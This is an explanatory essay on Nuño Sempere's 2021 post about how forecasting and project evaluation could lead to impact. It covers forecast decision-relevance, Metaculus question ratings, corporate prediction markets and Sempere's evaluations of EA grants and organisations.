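# Nuño Sempere's "Pathways to impact for forecasting and evaluation"

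## What the post says and why it was written

Judgmental forecasting means assigning probabilities to future events by reading and reasoning about them, then scoring those probabilities against what happened. The scoring separates it from punditry. A commentator can warn for years that war is coming, whereas a forecaster might give a 10% chance of a war between the United States and China before 2035, on a question with written terms for what would count, and later be scored on that number.

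Most of this happens on forecasting platforms, websites that collect and combine many people's forecasts on set questions. Metaculus, one of the best known, explains its procedure in its FAQ. Moderators edit each question until any reader could judge the outcome. For example, a question can ask about the United States' score in a particular freedom report for 2050, but not "When will the United States collapse?" The site then publishes the median of its users' probabilities, with more weight on recent ones, as the community prediction. Once the answer is known, each user gets a score, and the scores from many questions form a track record. Metaculus users stake no money. In prediction markets, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, and observers read the price as a probability.

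A bad scoring rule would reward forecasters for reporting probabilities they don't believe. A common rule that avoids this is the Brier score, which in its simplest form is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. If a forecaster believes an event is 70% likely, reporting 70% gives an expected score of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. Reporting 90% gives 0.7 × 0.1² + 0.3 × 0.9² = 0.25, and any number other than 70% gives a worse expected score than 0.21. Because forecasters do best under such a rule by reporting what they believe, a long track record is decent evidence of skill. People with top records in forecasting tournaments are called superforecasters, a term from the political scientist Philip Tetlock's research.

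Metaculus reports in *Less Noise, More Truth* that its community prediction landed in the 99.5th percentile of one large public tournament in 2023 and the 97.7th in 2024. But an accurate probability does good only if some chain of causes leads from it to a better world. People in effective altruism (EA), the movement of donors and organisations that tries to do the most good per unit of money or time, call such a chain a pathway to impact. Nuño Sempere's *Pathways to impact for forecasting and evaluation* (2021) tries to draw these pathways for forecasting and for evaluation, by which he means an outside assessment of how valuable a project, grant, organisation or piece of research is.

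### The author and the occasion

Sempere started out on Good Judgment Open and CSET-Foretell, two public forecasting platforms. He, Misha Yagudin and Eli Lifland then became the main founders of the forecasting team Samotsvety, which won the CSET-Foretell competition by a wide margin. The blogger Scott Alexander wrote that the team's relative Brier score, which compares a team's errors with other people's on the same questions, was around twice as good as the next-best team's. Sempere had also published evaluations, including two in June 2021, one of organisations working on the long-term future and one of how the 2018–2019 grantees of the Long-Term Future Fund, an EA grantmaker, had done.

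When Sempere wrote the post, he worked at the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute (QURI), a nonprofit that Ozzie Gooen started in 2019 to research reasoning under uncertainty and build software for it. In November 2021, its only staff were Gooen and Sempere. Sempere has since left and runs Sentinel, a team that watches for large-scale risks. Gooen announced in *QURI is moving into maintenance mode* (2026) that QURI would have no full-time employees, do no new research, and only keep its main software running.

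The post, dated 25 November 2021, came out of QURI's strategy work. Sempere wanted to write down the pathways as he saw them, and he told readers that their comments might change QURI's work the following year. He described the post as his views "after thinking about this for a few days". So it is a planning document by a two-person organisation, with a few paragraphs of prose around two main diagrams, one for forecasting and one for evaluation. It contains no data on whether any of the pathways had worked.

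### Four routes for forecasting

Sempere rates two routes to impact as the most important for forecasting: forecasts can influence decisions, and forecasting can identify people who are good at it and go on to do valuable things. He also lists two secondary routes, in which individual forecasters or forecasting expertise that outsiders can recognise could improve the judgment of whole communities. Comments on the post mention boxes for "track record" and "model of the world", and Yagudin discusses another label, "epistemic health". In the prose, Sempere gives no examples and doesn't state the steps between forecast and benefit, but other people in the same small field supply plenty of both.

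For a forecast to affect a decision, somebody has to face a choice, the forecasting question has to bear on that choice, the answer has to arrive in time, and the person has to act differently because of it. A forecast's chance of meeting these conditions is usually called its decision-relevance. Lifland's *Bottlenecks to more impactful crowd forecasting* (2021) lists choices he would like forecasts to influence. These include how Open Philanthropy, the large funder now called Coefficient Giving, should divide its grants within global health and development, and which causes the careers organisation 80,000 Hours should recommend that people work on.

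A forecast helps most with such a choice when it is conditional, meaning that it gives the probability of an outcome if somebody does, or does not, take some action. Metaculus has a format for this called the conditional pair. Suppose forecasters give a country a 40% chance of halving its emissions by 2040 if it passes a carbon tax and a 25% chance if it does not. A minister who trusts the forecasters can weigh the 15-point difference against the cost of the tax. In *Prepping for the Climate Tipping Points Tournament with Metaculus' Gaia Dempsey*, an interview with the Federation of American Scientists, Dempsey promised that the method would make the relative value of policies "unmistakably clear".

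That is too strong, because Metaculus annuls the "if not" half of the pair when the country passes the tax, so one side of every comparison goes unscored. The tax may also not be the cause of the 15-point gap, since countries that pass carbon taxes may be the ones that were going to cut emissions anyway. The interview took place before the tournament and describes what was intended, so it isn't evidence that a policymaker used the result. Sempere also came to share a larger doubt about whether forecasts reach decisions at all.

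Forecasting tournaments can also help identify good forecasters, even if nobody reads the forecasts. A tournament puts the same questions to hundreds of people, scores them, and produces a ranking that doesn't depend on degrees or connections. An employer or funder can then approach the people at the top. Linch Zhang, in *Potentially great ways forecasting can improve the longterm future* (2022), lists large tournaments as a "talent training and vetting pipeline". For this purpose the questions could be about almost anything, provided that they resolve quickly and test judgment. Someone who wants forecasts to inform decisions would accept slow, awkward questions if they bore on an important choice, so a platform designed for both purposes has to trade one off against the other.

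Sempere's own career is an example of the talent route. He did well on public forecasting platforms, formed the team Samotsvety with others who had done well, and now runs Sentinel, which staffs its foresight team with top Samotsvety forecasters. They monitor current events, estimate the chance that these lead to a global catastrophe, and alert an emergency response team when the risk looks high enough. His career is evidence that the first steps of the route can happen. It is weaker evidence for the last step, because it doesn't show what these people would have done without the tournaments or how much good Sentinel does.

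A commenter, MaxRa, wondered whether answering questions well is a different skill from thinking up important ones, which had come to impress him more. Sempere thought the two were similar because both draw on the ability to get oriented in a new subject. He suggested that domain experts could write the questions and forecasters answer them, but admitted that he had not thought much about it. If the skills do differ, a tournament that ranks people by their answers will miss some of the most valuable people, those who are good at thinking up questions.

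The secondary route, through recognisable expertise, depends on outsiders being able to see who has been right. Alexander gave a small example when he wrote that if the point of tournaments is to learn whom to trust, the matter was settled and the answer was Samotsvety. When Samotsvety published estimates of nuclear risk in March 2022, the team's record on other questions gave EA readers who knew nothing about nuclear strategy a decent reason to take the estimates seriously. However, a record built on questions that resolve within months is weaker evidence about rare catastrophes.

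Zhang considers a broader version, in which forecasting with mass appeal improves society's reasoning. He calls the idea promising and probably good on balance, but he is not sure that it would do more good than harm. He worries that altruistic groups currently reason better than the rest of the world and would squander that advantage. In Sempere's more modest version, a community gets better at knowing whom to listen to.

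The best evidence for the route through individual forecasters is Yagudin's comment under the post. He wrote that after about six months on Good Judgment Open and Foretell, he was struck by how badly many participants did, while he and his teammates did well without notable effort. He became "notably less deferent to community consensus" and less inclined to modest epistemology, the view that people should give heavy weight to what most people or most experts believe. He considered this a significant personal benefit.

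Yagudin is reporting only on himself, and the benefit he describes is his own. Any benefit to the community depends on what he does with his new independence, but there is a plausible mechanism. Metaculus attributes the accuracy of crowds to individual biases balancing out, provided the whole group doesn't share the same bias. People who defer to one another do share biases, so a member who stops deferring adds information the group lacked. This works for someone with Yagudin's scores, but a forecaster with poor scores should defer more, which would also improve the community's judgment.

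Sempere put his guesses about the main pathways in bold in the diagrams, and noted that readers could disagree with those guesses and still accept the rest. Lifland, who commented on the draft, comes close to this position. In his own post on bottlenecks, he acknowledges that forecasting has several routes to impact, but he expects the most from direct effects on important decisions. Sempere counts talent as a main pathway alongside decisions. He doesn't argue for that ranking in the post or estimate how much larger the main pathways are than the secondary ones.

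### The further diagrams and Gooen's criticism

A minute after publishing, Sempere added two more diagrams in a comment and said that he was "significantly less satisfied" with them. He found the general pathway for software rather abstract, so one diagram approximated why a particular tool, Metaforecast, "is or could be valuable". Metaforecast, which he and Gooen had introduced in March 2021, was a search engine for forecasts from many platforms. Its value therefore depended on the same routes as the value of forecasting itself, and also on people looking up probabilities if this was easy enough. By 2026 it had not been working for some time, and Gooen said that QURI would formally wind it down.

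The other extra diagram showed QURI. Sempere described the organisation's pathway as the sum of the pathways for its forecasting, evaluations, research and software, plus perhaps an adjustment for mentorship, its power to coordinate others and help with funding. Gooen thought the diagram was a good attempt and said he would change a few details.

Sempere drew the diagrams mostly to clarify his own thinking, since he thought most of the benefit came from having to think about the content. He also thought they might make QURI's assumptions explicit enough for outsiders to criticise, and that the forecasting and evaluation diagrams might be useful to Metaculus, other platforms and people considering commissioning evaluations. He added that such diagrams were easier to make over a long period than in one sitting, because one could come back to the parts that seemed to be missing.

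Gooen, who had seen an earlier version, commented publicly on the post. He agreed with many of the details and said that the exercise had given him and Sempere, QURI's whole staff in 2021, a shared understanding. He doubted that it would help anyone else much. He found the diagrams messy and would have made everything flow from left to right, tidied the arrows, cut perhaps 30% of the nodes and used a neater program, though he conceded that this would have taken a lot of work. He did not blame readers who gave up after one look. Some of the mess probably came from Excalidraw, the simple sketching program Sempere had used. *Excalidraw why and how to use it*, a guide on the EA Forum, calls it unsuited to really complex diagrams.

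Gooen also complained that some choices about the causal paths felt "fairly ad-hoc" even though each made sense in isolation, a problem better software would not have fixed. He concluded that the diagrams could help a few people grasp the main factors but were hard to use for winning broad agreement. The four forecasting routes overlap in a way that supports his view. Samotsvety's record could go under the identification of good forecasters, because it led to jobs at Sentinel, under recognisable expertise, because EA readers came to trust the team, or under individual forecasters who improve their community, because of the work's effect on Yagudin. Anyone adding up the value of forecasting from the diagram would have to decide where to count the record, and could easily count it three times.

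## Do forecasts change decisions? Sempere's doubts and the replies

Even an accurate forecast has no value for decision-making if it changes nobody's choices. *Prediction Markets in The Corporate Setting* (Yagudin, Sempere and Lifland, 2021) defines the value of information as the difference in value between the decisions people make before and after they have it.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a $1m grant produces $2m of good if the project succeeds and nothing if it fails. The funder thinks success is 60% likely, so the grant has an expected surplus of $200,000. Forecasters offer to study the project, and the funder sees a one-in-three chance that they will put success at 40% and a two-in-three chance that they will put it at 70%, which averages to the original 60%. At 70%, the funder still makes the grant, with an expected surplus of $400,000. At 40%, the grant would lose $200,000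 on average, so a funder who acts on the forecast doesn't make it. The expected surplus with the forecast is two-thirds of $400,000, or about $267,000, compared with $200,000 without it, so the forecast is worth about $67,000.

If the funder follows forecasters only one time in four, the value drops to about $17,000, which may be less than the forecast costs. If the forecast could only be 55% or 65%, it would be worth nothing, because the funder breaks even at 50% and would make the grant either way.

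### Two hundred Metaculus questions

In October 2021, a month before the pathways post, Sempere tried to estimate how many real questions could change a decision. For *An estimate of the value of Metaculus questions*, he rated 200 randomly chosen Metaculus questions on three scales.

| Scale | Lowest rating | Highest rating |
|---|---|---|
| Decision-relevance | 0: almost certainly changes no decision | 4: somebody will read the forecast and decide differently |
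| Forecasting fit | 1: forecasting doesn't solve the problem | 4: perfectly suited to forecasters |
| Scope | 0.5: one detail of one organisation | 5: affects many countries, or a few very important ones |

The middle ratings for decision-relevance depended on how many steps lay between the forecast and a decision. He gave lower ratings for fit to questions that financial markets, pollsters or reliable experts already covered. He then multiplied the three numbers, so the maximum score was 80 and a question with no decision-relevance scored zero.

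Sempere concluded that most Metaculus questions don't influence decisions directly, but that a few combine large scope, high decision-relevance and good fit. He published the raw ratings in a code update titled *feat: Download questions more conveniently* (2021). Of the 201 questions in that file, 37 score 4 or more for decision-relevance. Another 135 score 2 or less, which means that they had no effect on a decision, or that any effect was more than one step or an unknown number of steps away. All but one of the 201 score 3 or 4 for fit. So Metaculus was good at writing questions that forecasters could answer, and Sempere thought the next bottleneck was making the answers guide action. Part of the difficulty is that small organisations are easier to influence than large ones, so the questions most likely to change a decision often have little scope.

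Ten questions scored the full 80. Sempere assumed, for the sake of argument, that good forecasts on each were worth $2,000 a year. Metaculus had 1,818 questions with more than ten predictions, so he scaled the ten up by 1,818/200. He then divided by 0.8, on the assumption that the best questions account for 80% of the total value:

$2,000 × 10 × 1,818/200 ÷ 0.8 ≈ $225,000 a year.

He suggested that the EA community could pay Metaculus in proportion to such an estimate, as an incentive to write more valuable questions.

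The $2,000 is a guess, and the total is proportional to it. A forecast like the one in the grant example would be worth more than thirty times $2,000 if the decision-maker heeded it, and nothing if they ignored it. In the comments, Sempere conceded that the total could be too high, particularly if nobody changes a decision because of Metaculus.

The ratings are also one person's impressions, and some of them look odd. One of the ten top questions was how many hours the first artificial general intelligence (AI about as capable as people in all areas) had been online before it was publicly announced, according to the consensus of historians fifty years later. It's hard to see whose decision that would change. Another, about an EU animal welfare label, reached 80 only because Sempere typed a 5 on a scale that stops at 4. Three more were about fighting between China and Taiwan, and a reader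 of one of those forecasts gains less from the other two.

Multiplying the ratings favours questions with broad scope. A question about the peak in weekly visits for COVID-like illness in Virginia got top marks for decision-relevance and fit but scored only 32, because it concerned one US state. Yet Virginia's health department is one of the few organisations known to use Metaculus forecasts. Sempere admitted that the method was inelegant. A commenter found that adding the ratings instead barely changed the order of the top half, so the choice of ratings probably matters more than the arithmetic.

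Commenters also challenged what Sempere meant by a useful question. He had dismissed questions such as whether Israel will recognise Palestine by 2070, because the events seemed too large for anyone to influence. One commenter replied that a map is more useful if it marks the booby traps, even if travellers can only step around them and not disarm them. This seems right, since a forecast can help people decide how to respond to an event they can't influence. Sempere's own top marks for the Taiwan questions suggest that he partly agreed. But the forecast still has to reach people who face such a decision. Sempere considered that a forecast about Hong Kong might persuade people to emigrate, for example, but doubted that Metaculus had many readers there who were thinking of leaving.

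A commenter also suggested asking people whether they look at Metaculus questions and whether a forecast has ever changed what they did. Their answers would be better evidence than one forecaster's ratings, although people don't always know what changed their minds.

### Lifland's three conditions

Lifland wrote in his post on bottlenecks that he knew of few cases in which crowd forecasts had affected important decisions. For that to happen, he argued, people have to write questions whose answers would affect such decisions, the forecasts have to be accurate and trustworthy enough, and the people in charge have to be willing to use them. He doubted that unwillingness was the main obstacle within EA, because he had seen organisations that were keen on crowd forecasts but didn't get useful ones.

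Lifland's possible success stories all came from the COVID pandemic. *Forbes* reported that El Paso's city government had found Metaculus's predictions useful, and a Metaculus tournament supported the Virginia health department's planning. Metaculus and Good Judgment Open also sent forecasts to the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), though Lifland wasn't sure that these affected its decisions. Metaculus later credited its forecasters with strengthening the CDC's flu forecasts for 2023–24, but better forecasts don't show that the CDC's decisions changed. The pandemic cases fit a suggestion in Sempere's study that Metaculus may be most valuable at the start of emergencies. Officials then need numbers within weeks, and the questions resolve quickly enough to show whether the forecasters deserve trust.

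Lifland was more confident about the failures. Open Philanthropy had funded a Metaculus tournament on AI progress, one of the best-funded efforts he knew of, but he expected it to have no impact. In the round he discussed, each question drew only 25 to 35 forecasters, who left few comments, and the skill was mostly in extending trend lines. On a set of animal welfare questions from the research organisation Rethink Priorities, the question writer also wrote most of the comments. Lifland suspected that most of the 25 to 45 forecasters on each question were skimming it and slightly adjusting the existing forecast.

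Lifland blamed the incentives, using himself as an example. Metaculus's leaderboard rewarded spending a little time on many questions, so he spent several months forecasting everything due to resolve within a year and a half. He also noticed that when he explained a forecast, other people moved towards it and he lost his advantage, so he explained less. A decision-maker then gets a number without the reasoning behind it, and Lifland said he wouldn't have trusted the results as a substantial input into important decisions. He proposed giving important questions more weight on leaderboards and offering prizes for comments that change other people's forecasts. He also suggested basing questions on disagreements. If one person expects transformative AI by 2030 and another after 2100, they could look for an event in the next year or two on which their predictions differ.

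Some people hope instead that forecasting will slightly improve thousands of small decisions. Lifland was sceptical because some decisions matter vastly more than others, writing a good question and attracting enough competent forecasters takes a lot of effort, and he struggled to imagine how most Metaculus questions would affect even minor decisions. The objection about effort is weaker now than in 2021. Dan Schwarz, a former chief technology officer of Metaculus, argues in Asterisk's *Are Prediction Markets Good for Anything?* (2026) that people already get implicit forecasts whenever they ask AI chatbots for advice, including on matters that nobody could turn into a well-defined question. Schwarz runs a company that sells AI forecasting, but the point stands, and a forecast that takes almost no effort can be worth getting even for a minor decision.

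### Companies that tried prediction markets

Companies look like a promising place for forecasts to change decisions, because the same firm can write the question, pay for the answer and act on it. In 2021 the AI lending company Upstart asked Yagudin, Sempere and Lifland whether it should run prediction markets among its staff. They found that many firms had tried them, including Google, Microsoft, Ford, Siemens and Hewlett-Packard, and that the markets were often accurate. A market at Siemens predicted that the firm would miss a software deadline, even though its planning tools suggested it could meet it. In a study of three firms, the markets' forecasts had up to 25% lower mean squared error than those of experts.

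Most firms nevertheless dropped their markets after a trial. Hewlett-Packard's seems to have ended when the academic collaboration behind it did, and Google's first one stopped after its main advocates left. Yagudin and colleagues were much more confident that companies drop these markets than they were about why, but they collected many possible explanations.

Cost is one problem with prediction markets inside companies. If 20 employees on $50 to $500 an hour each spend one to four hours on a market, the firm pays between $1,000 and $40,000 in wages for a single question. Even a 20% improvement in decisions might be too small for managers to notice. Often the forecast also wouldn't change what employees do. Salespeople already have strong incentives to sell, so a sales forecast may not raise sales, and a team that is behind schedule may take the same measures to catch up whatever the market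 price is. The questions most relevant to a decision may attract few informed traders, while less relevant questions about outside events attract more interest.

Robin Hanson, an economist who has promoted prediction markets for decades, thinks they fail because they are politically disruptive. In his example, the head of a hiring committee wants a decent candidate who will strengthen the head's faction, and doesn't want a market price showing who would be best for the company. Markets can also hurt morale by turning colleagues into winners and losers who root for opposite outcomes.

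All three advised against a company-wide market. Yagudin worried that it could harm the social fabric of a fairly small company, but thought engineers could hold a tournament on how long tasks would take. Lifland was uncertain and would have started with low-effort methods, such as rounds of anonymous estimates. Sempere preferred dull explanations, such as high overhead and low performance, to Hanson's. He argued that if the markets were worth it, companies such as Google and Microsoft would already be using them. This argument is weaker than it looked, because Schwarz says he created Google's current internal market in 2020. But he filled it with entertaining questions to attract users, so its survival doesn't show that managers act on the prices.

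### Governments and self-defeating forecasts

In a comment on the pathways post, MaxRa hoped that the success of Metaculus and similar sites would lead government institutions to make probabilistic predictions for important projects. Sempere was "fairly skeptical" about national governments. He wrote that people had been trying such things in the United States "since at least 1964 and mostly failing".

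He did not explain the date, but in 1964 Sherman Kent, a CIA analyst, published a well-known essay on words that express probability. Kent had asked 23 NATO analysts to turn phrases from intelligence reports into numbers, and "probable" meant 30% to one and 80% to another. According to Asterisk's *How Not To Predict The Future*, Kent recommended a few consistent expressions for odds, and the intelligence community largely ignored him. The El Paso and Virginia cases are compatible with Sempere's scepticism, because local officials there needed particular numbers and nobody had to change how people in a national government think.

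Josh Morrison, another commenter, wanted to write the forecast into the decision procedure. Once a forecasting system had a long enough record, the US Food and Drug Administration could authorise any drug to which the system gave a better than 95% chance of being licensed, or of being effective. Parties to a contract could use reliable forecasters in arbitration in the same way. This would deal with the problem of unwilling users, since the decision would follow automatically from the forecast. Morrison acknowledged that people would try to game a forecast when so much depended on it. A drug company that expects to earn billions from an approval could afford to spend millions pushing up a market price. The version based on licensing is also circular, because forecasters who expect the rule to approve the drug would be right to predict a licence. Forecasting effectiveness avoids this problem,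 but somebody must then measure effectiveness after the approval.

A forecast can also make itself wrong by changing what people do. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an epidemic has a 60% chance of overwhelming the hospitals if the government does nothing and a 10% chance if it closes the schools, and that the government will close them if forecasters publish any figure above 30%. If they publish 60%, the government closes the schools and the real chance falls to 10%. If they publish 10%, the government does nothing and the real chance is 60%. No figure they publish can match the real chance. Forecasters who publish 60% will probably also get a poor Brier score of 0.36, because the closure will probably prevent the outcome they forecast.

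A commenter on the Metaculus study had run into this problem while researching forecasts for government policy. It doesn't arise with hurricanes, because preparing for a storm doesn't change its path. Sempere answered that conditional forecasts perhaps solve it in practice. Forecasters can say 60% if schools stay open and 10% if they close, and both numbers can be right whatever the government does. But one forecast in every conditional pair goes unscored. If the schools close, it's the 60%, so forecasters have little to gain from taking care over it. Sempere therefore proposed using ordinary scored questions to find trustworthy forecasters, then asking them the unscorable ones. That relies on their honesty, which he thought would be easier to secure within EA.

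### Sempere's later view

Sempere was no more optimistic in 2023, when he argued in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* that forecasts are most valuable when somebody commissions them for a specific decision, and that AI forecasts had mostly lacked this connection. For example, someone deciding whether to found a startup could ask how often startups succeed, how often their friends' startups succeed and what steps lie between now and success, and then compare the likely earnings with those of an ordinary job. By contrast, the first questions in Metaculus's AI tournament were about things like how many research papers on language processing would appear by 2030. Sempere suggested asking whether particular safety research programmes would succeed, or how Open Philanthropy would later judge its own AI safety grants, though he admitted that these might be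 worse forecasting questions.

Many of the most important questions, such as whether AI will permanently disempower humanity, also resolve too late for the answer to be of use. Short-term track records are an imperfect substitute because they can reward the wrong habits. If a catastrophe has a 2% chance each year, forecasters who say 0% will usually score better for decades than those who say 2%. Sempere now also counted self-defeating forecasts as an obstacle, because once people take precautions, nobody can score a forecast of what would have happened without them.

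He still thought that forecasting "does OK" compared with the other ways the EA community had tried to understand AI, such as books, think-tank reports, online debate and deference to prominent intellectuals. None of these seemed great to him, and he thought the more pundit-like ones might be worse. He expected a brilliant theorist on a good day to do better than forecasting, but a funder has to know in advance who the brilliant theorist is.

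In a November 2022 comment on *Is AI forecasting a waste of effort on the margin?*, Sempere wrote that the nuclear risk estimates he made with Samotsvety had "affected some decisions". By December 2025, though, he was calling the general difficulty of getting forecasts used the "Cassandra problem", after the prophetess in Greek myth whom nobody believed. He wrote in his newsletter *Feedback loops for forecasting funding, builders' programs, corporate forecasting* (2025) that being right doesn't matter if nobody has put the predictions where people will use them. He had come to value distribution and decision support alongside the forecasts themselves, and posted more on Twitter as a result.

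In *AI 2040, forecasting founders, capital allocation, the end of OpenPhilanthropy's forecasting programme* (April 2026), he applied the same worry to prediction markets. He wrote that they are hard to connect to real decisions, so there may be a temptation to turn them into casinos. He contrasted them with the stock market, where an investor who backs a founder both predicts success and helps bring it about. This applies most to investors who buy new shares, because buying existing shares from another investor gives the founder no money.

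Schwarz's figures support the worry about casinos. The two biggest prediction markets are Kalshi and Polymarket. Sports account for about 90% of the trading volume on Kalshi, and sports, cryptocurrency prices and elections account for over 80% on Polymarket. Schwarz sorted through about 194,000 markets and judged 6,797 potentially useful. He also says that Metaculus, where he used to work, has produced thousands of well-calibrated forecasts over more than ten years but has had "minimal institutional impact", and that users of forecasts have not adopted its conditional questions either.

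Sempere does describe one clear case of a forecast changing a decision. In February 2020 he learned about COVID-19 from Metaculus and cancelled a trip that would have left him stranded. He also sees demand for markets on wars and similar risks, which can help a shipping company route a vessel away from a conflict in a way that share prices can't. Much of his evidence for that demand is that newspapers increasingly quote the odds, which doesn't show that shipping companies act on them.

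## How evaluating projects is meant to change decisions

The second diagram in Sempere's pathways post covers evaluations, such as his own ratings of Metaculus questions. It shows evaluators finding faults or possible improvements, and making systematic the thinking that people used to do by intuition. This leads either to better execution of something people were going to do anyway, or to better prioritisation, because people learn how their options differ. For example, an evaluator might notice that a research group publishes its results too late to be useful. The group could improve its execution by publishing sooner, or a donor who had backed it on a hunch could prioritise better by comparing it with three others and moving the money.

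Sempere warned that criticism might not lead to better execution, so influencing where money and labour go might matter more. He gave no reason in the post, but his other work suggests one. When he recommended that a UK parliamentary group on future generations expand, he doubted that the idea would be new to its staff. An outsider who spends a few days evaluating a project will rarely surprise the people who work on it full time, but can teach more to a donor who is choosing among a dozen projects and knows much less about each.

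Sempere worried most that people would take noisy evaluations too seriously and defer too much to imperfect evaluators. Deferring can do harm even if the evaluator has better judgment than anyone who defers. If nine grantmakers vote on which of two projects to fund, each has a 70% chance of picking the better one, and their mistakes are independent, the majority will be right about 90% of the time. If all nine instead follow an evaluator who is right 80% of the time, each member votes better than before, but the committee is right only 80% of the time. Grantmakers in a small community probably share many of their mistakes, so the real loss would be smaller.

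Sempere was less worried about buy-in. EA readers had received some of his evaluations fairly warmly, and funders seemed keen to pay for more. Linch Zhang replied under the post in January 2022 that this wasn't much evidence. Funders might pay on the small chance that an evaluation turns out useful, or to be known for funding evaluations, and still not change direction as often as they should. Zhang is right that payment alone doesn't prove buy-in. Better evidence would be cases where somebody acted differently after reading an evaluation, and Sempere's own evaluations are a natural place to look.

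### Grants, organisations and a wiki

In *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (2021), Sempere checked the outcomes of 23 grants, worth $803,650, that the fund made in two rounds in 2018 and 2019. He searched briefly for each grantee on Google and two community forums, without contacting many people, and judged whether the grant had achieved its purpose or something similarly valuable. He left out five other grants because of possible conflicts of interest.

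| Outcome | Grants | Funding |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Not as successful as hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |

Eleven of the 23 grants did at least as well as expected, or 11 of 17 excluding those with very little information. It isn't obvious which figure is fairer, because Sempere followed up with some of the grantees he knew little about and found that they had produced work that was unpublished or hard to find. Readers disagreed about what the fund should learn. Sempere put the success rate at 30 to 40% and found it intuitively disappointing, while one commenter's first reaction was that the fund wasn't taking enough risks.

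Even successful grants were hard to value. Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI alignment, received $39,000, and his average views per video rose from about 20,000 to 107,000. Sempere rated the grant more successful than expected, but he couldn't tell whether the viewers became researchers or donors.

Sempere shared a private version, which gave a verdict on each grant, with some of the fund's members. Some found it at least somewhat useful, but there is no public record of them making or refusing a grant because of it. A commenter who had read the longer version said few of the grantees were a real surprise. If the fund's members weren't surprised either, they had little reason to change their grants.

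Eight days later, *Shallow evaluations of longtermist organizations* (Sempere, 2021) reviewed a dozen organisations that work on the long-term future. Sempere had hoped to produce numerical estimates like those of GiveWell, which ranks global health charities by how much good they do per dollar, but he didn't get that far. For each organisation, he listed questions one would have to answer to estimate its impact, gave tentative answers, and warned readers against using them in real decisions.

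The review of ALLFED, which studies how to feed people after a catastrophe such as a nuclear war, shows both the usefulness and the dangers of such an exercise. ALLFED's model gave about 95% confidence that extra money for its field would do more good than extra money for reducing AI risk. Sempere put in his own numbers and got about 50%. This was useful because it suggested that the case for working on emergency food was fairly robust but that ALLFED's confidence was not. After David Denkenberger of ALLFED replied, Sempere realised that he had probably misread one of the quantities. He corrected the model, which changed his estimates slightly, but didn't correct the post. He had also written that ALLFED hadn't answered his questions about its budget. ALLFED could find no such questions, and Sempere thought he had probably confused its web address with another.

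By his own count, the evaluation of the fund's grantees had two significant mistakes and about six minor ones, and an earlier evaluation of ten prize-winning forum posts had significant errors in at least three. He also often deferred to others' judgment. He relied on Open Philanthropy's continued funding when judging one think tank, on 80,000 Hours' review of itself when judging that organization, and on reputation when judging Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. A donor who trusted his verdict on the think tank would mostly have been trusting Open Philanthropy's judgment.

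When a commenter asked what the evaluations were for, Sempere said he wanted to see whether they could be done, learn about the field and show what QURI could do. Giving the organisations feedback was not a primary aim. He was curious whether the evaluations would change any largish donations, but neither he nor the donors seem to have reported any such change.

The buy-in Sempere described existed in the sense that people paid for evaluations. Less than three weeks after the pathways post, he published *External Evaluation of the EA Wiki* (2021), which Pablo Stafforini and Max Daniel had commissioned and the EA Infrastructure Fund had financed. He had data and forecasts for some of the wiki's metrics, but he had to speculate about the most important variables, such as its future growth and impact. He told readers to give that speculation as much weight as they gave his judgment in general.

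In the discussion that followed, one commenter praised the ideas and had added them to a handover document, in case a successor wanted to improve the wiki. None of these evaluations came closer to having an impact through better execution, but the successor still had to act on the ideas. Another commenter was interested in commissioning an evaluation of a different organisation, which supports Sempere's point about willingness to pay but doesn't answer Zhang's.

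Other evaluators had similar trouble telling whether their work mattered. Larks published an annual comparison of AI safety charities for years. In a comment on Eevee's *Why isn't there a charity evaluator for longtermist projects?* (2023), Larks wrote that the comparison had become a huge amount of somewhat painful work and that it was never clear how many people it helped. Some readers did say it had helped them, sometimes years later. The highlight was a mention by Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, but Larks didn't know of anything Suleyman had done as a result.

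### The criminal justice review

Sempere's most ambitious evaluation was of a funder's choice of cause. Between 2013 and 2021, Open Philanthropy gave about $200m to criminal justice reform in the United States. Sempere (2022), in *A Critical Review of Open Philanthropy's Bet On Criminal Justice Reform*, argued that the money would probably have done more good in global health. He compared the two by their cost per quality-adjusted life year (QALY), which is one year of life in full health. For large-scale reform, he multiplied six uncertain numbers:

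- 1.5 to 2.5 million prisoners
- a 25 to 75% cut in that number
- 0.2 to 6 QALYs lost per year in prison
- 5 to 50 years by which the campaign brings the cut forward
- a 1 to 10% chance of success
- 50 to 100% of the credit going to the funder

He then divided a campaign cost of $2bn to $20bn by the product. He used the same model, with different numbers, for closing Rikers, a notoriously bad New York jail. He made simpler estimates for GiveDirectly, which gives cash to poor people, and for the Against Malaria Foundation.

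| Use of the money | Range per QALY | Average per QALY, as corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Large-scale prison reform | $1,300–$290,000 | $8,160 |
| Closing Rikers | $200–$19,000 | $837 |
| GiveDirectly | $160–$2,700 | $690 |
| Against Malaria Foundation | $90–$800 | $245 |

The averages needed correcting because Sempere had at first taken the mean of the cost per QALY over all the possible outcomes, which is misleading. For example, a $1m project that is equally likely to produce 1,000 QALYs or 10 would cost $1,000 per QALY in one case and $100,000 in the other, for a mean of $50,500. But the project produces 505 QALYs on average, at about $1,980 each. Commenters pointed out the problem, and Sempere added better figures six days after publication. The average for large-scale reform fell from $76,000 to $8,160.

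His main conclusion still held, since large-scale reform looked about 33 times as expensive per QALY as malaria prevention. But the case against the best criminal justice grants nearly disappeared. Closing Rikers had looked more than five times as expensive as GiveDirectly, and now looked about a fifth more expensive.

The inputs were also open to dispute. One commenter, who had received money from Open Philanthropy, thought the funder would originally have expected a campaign to cost $500m to $5bn and have a 5 to 50% chance of success. With those numbers, Sempere's model gives about $400 per QALY, better than GiveDirectly. His main model also left out the savings from holding fewer prisoners and the crimes that released prisoners might commit, though he made a rough attempt to account for both in an appendix.

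The review can't have caused Open Philanthropy to leave criminal justice reform, because Robinson and Berger (2021) had announced the exit seven months earlier in *Our criminal justice reform program is now an independent organisation*. The exit is still decent evidence that evaluation can change decisions through prioritisation, but the evaluation behind it was Open Philanthropy's own. In 2019 the funder had written that GiveWell's top charities were becoming harder to beat, and when it left criminal justice, it explained that global health was significantly more cost-effective. Sempere complained that this took two years and another $100m, including $50m to launch the independent organisation.

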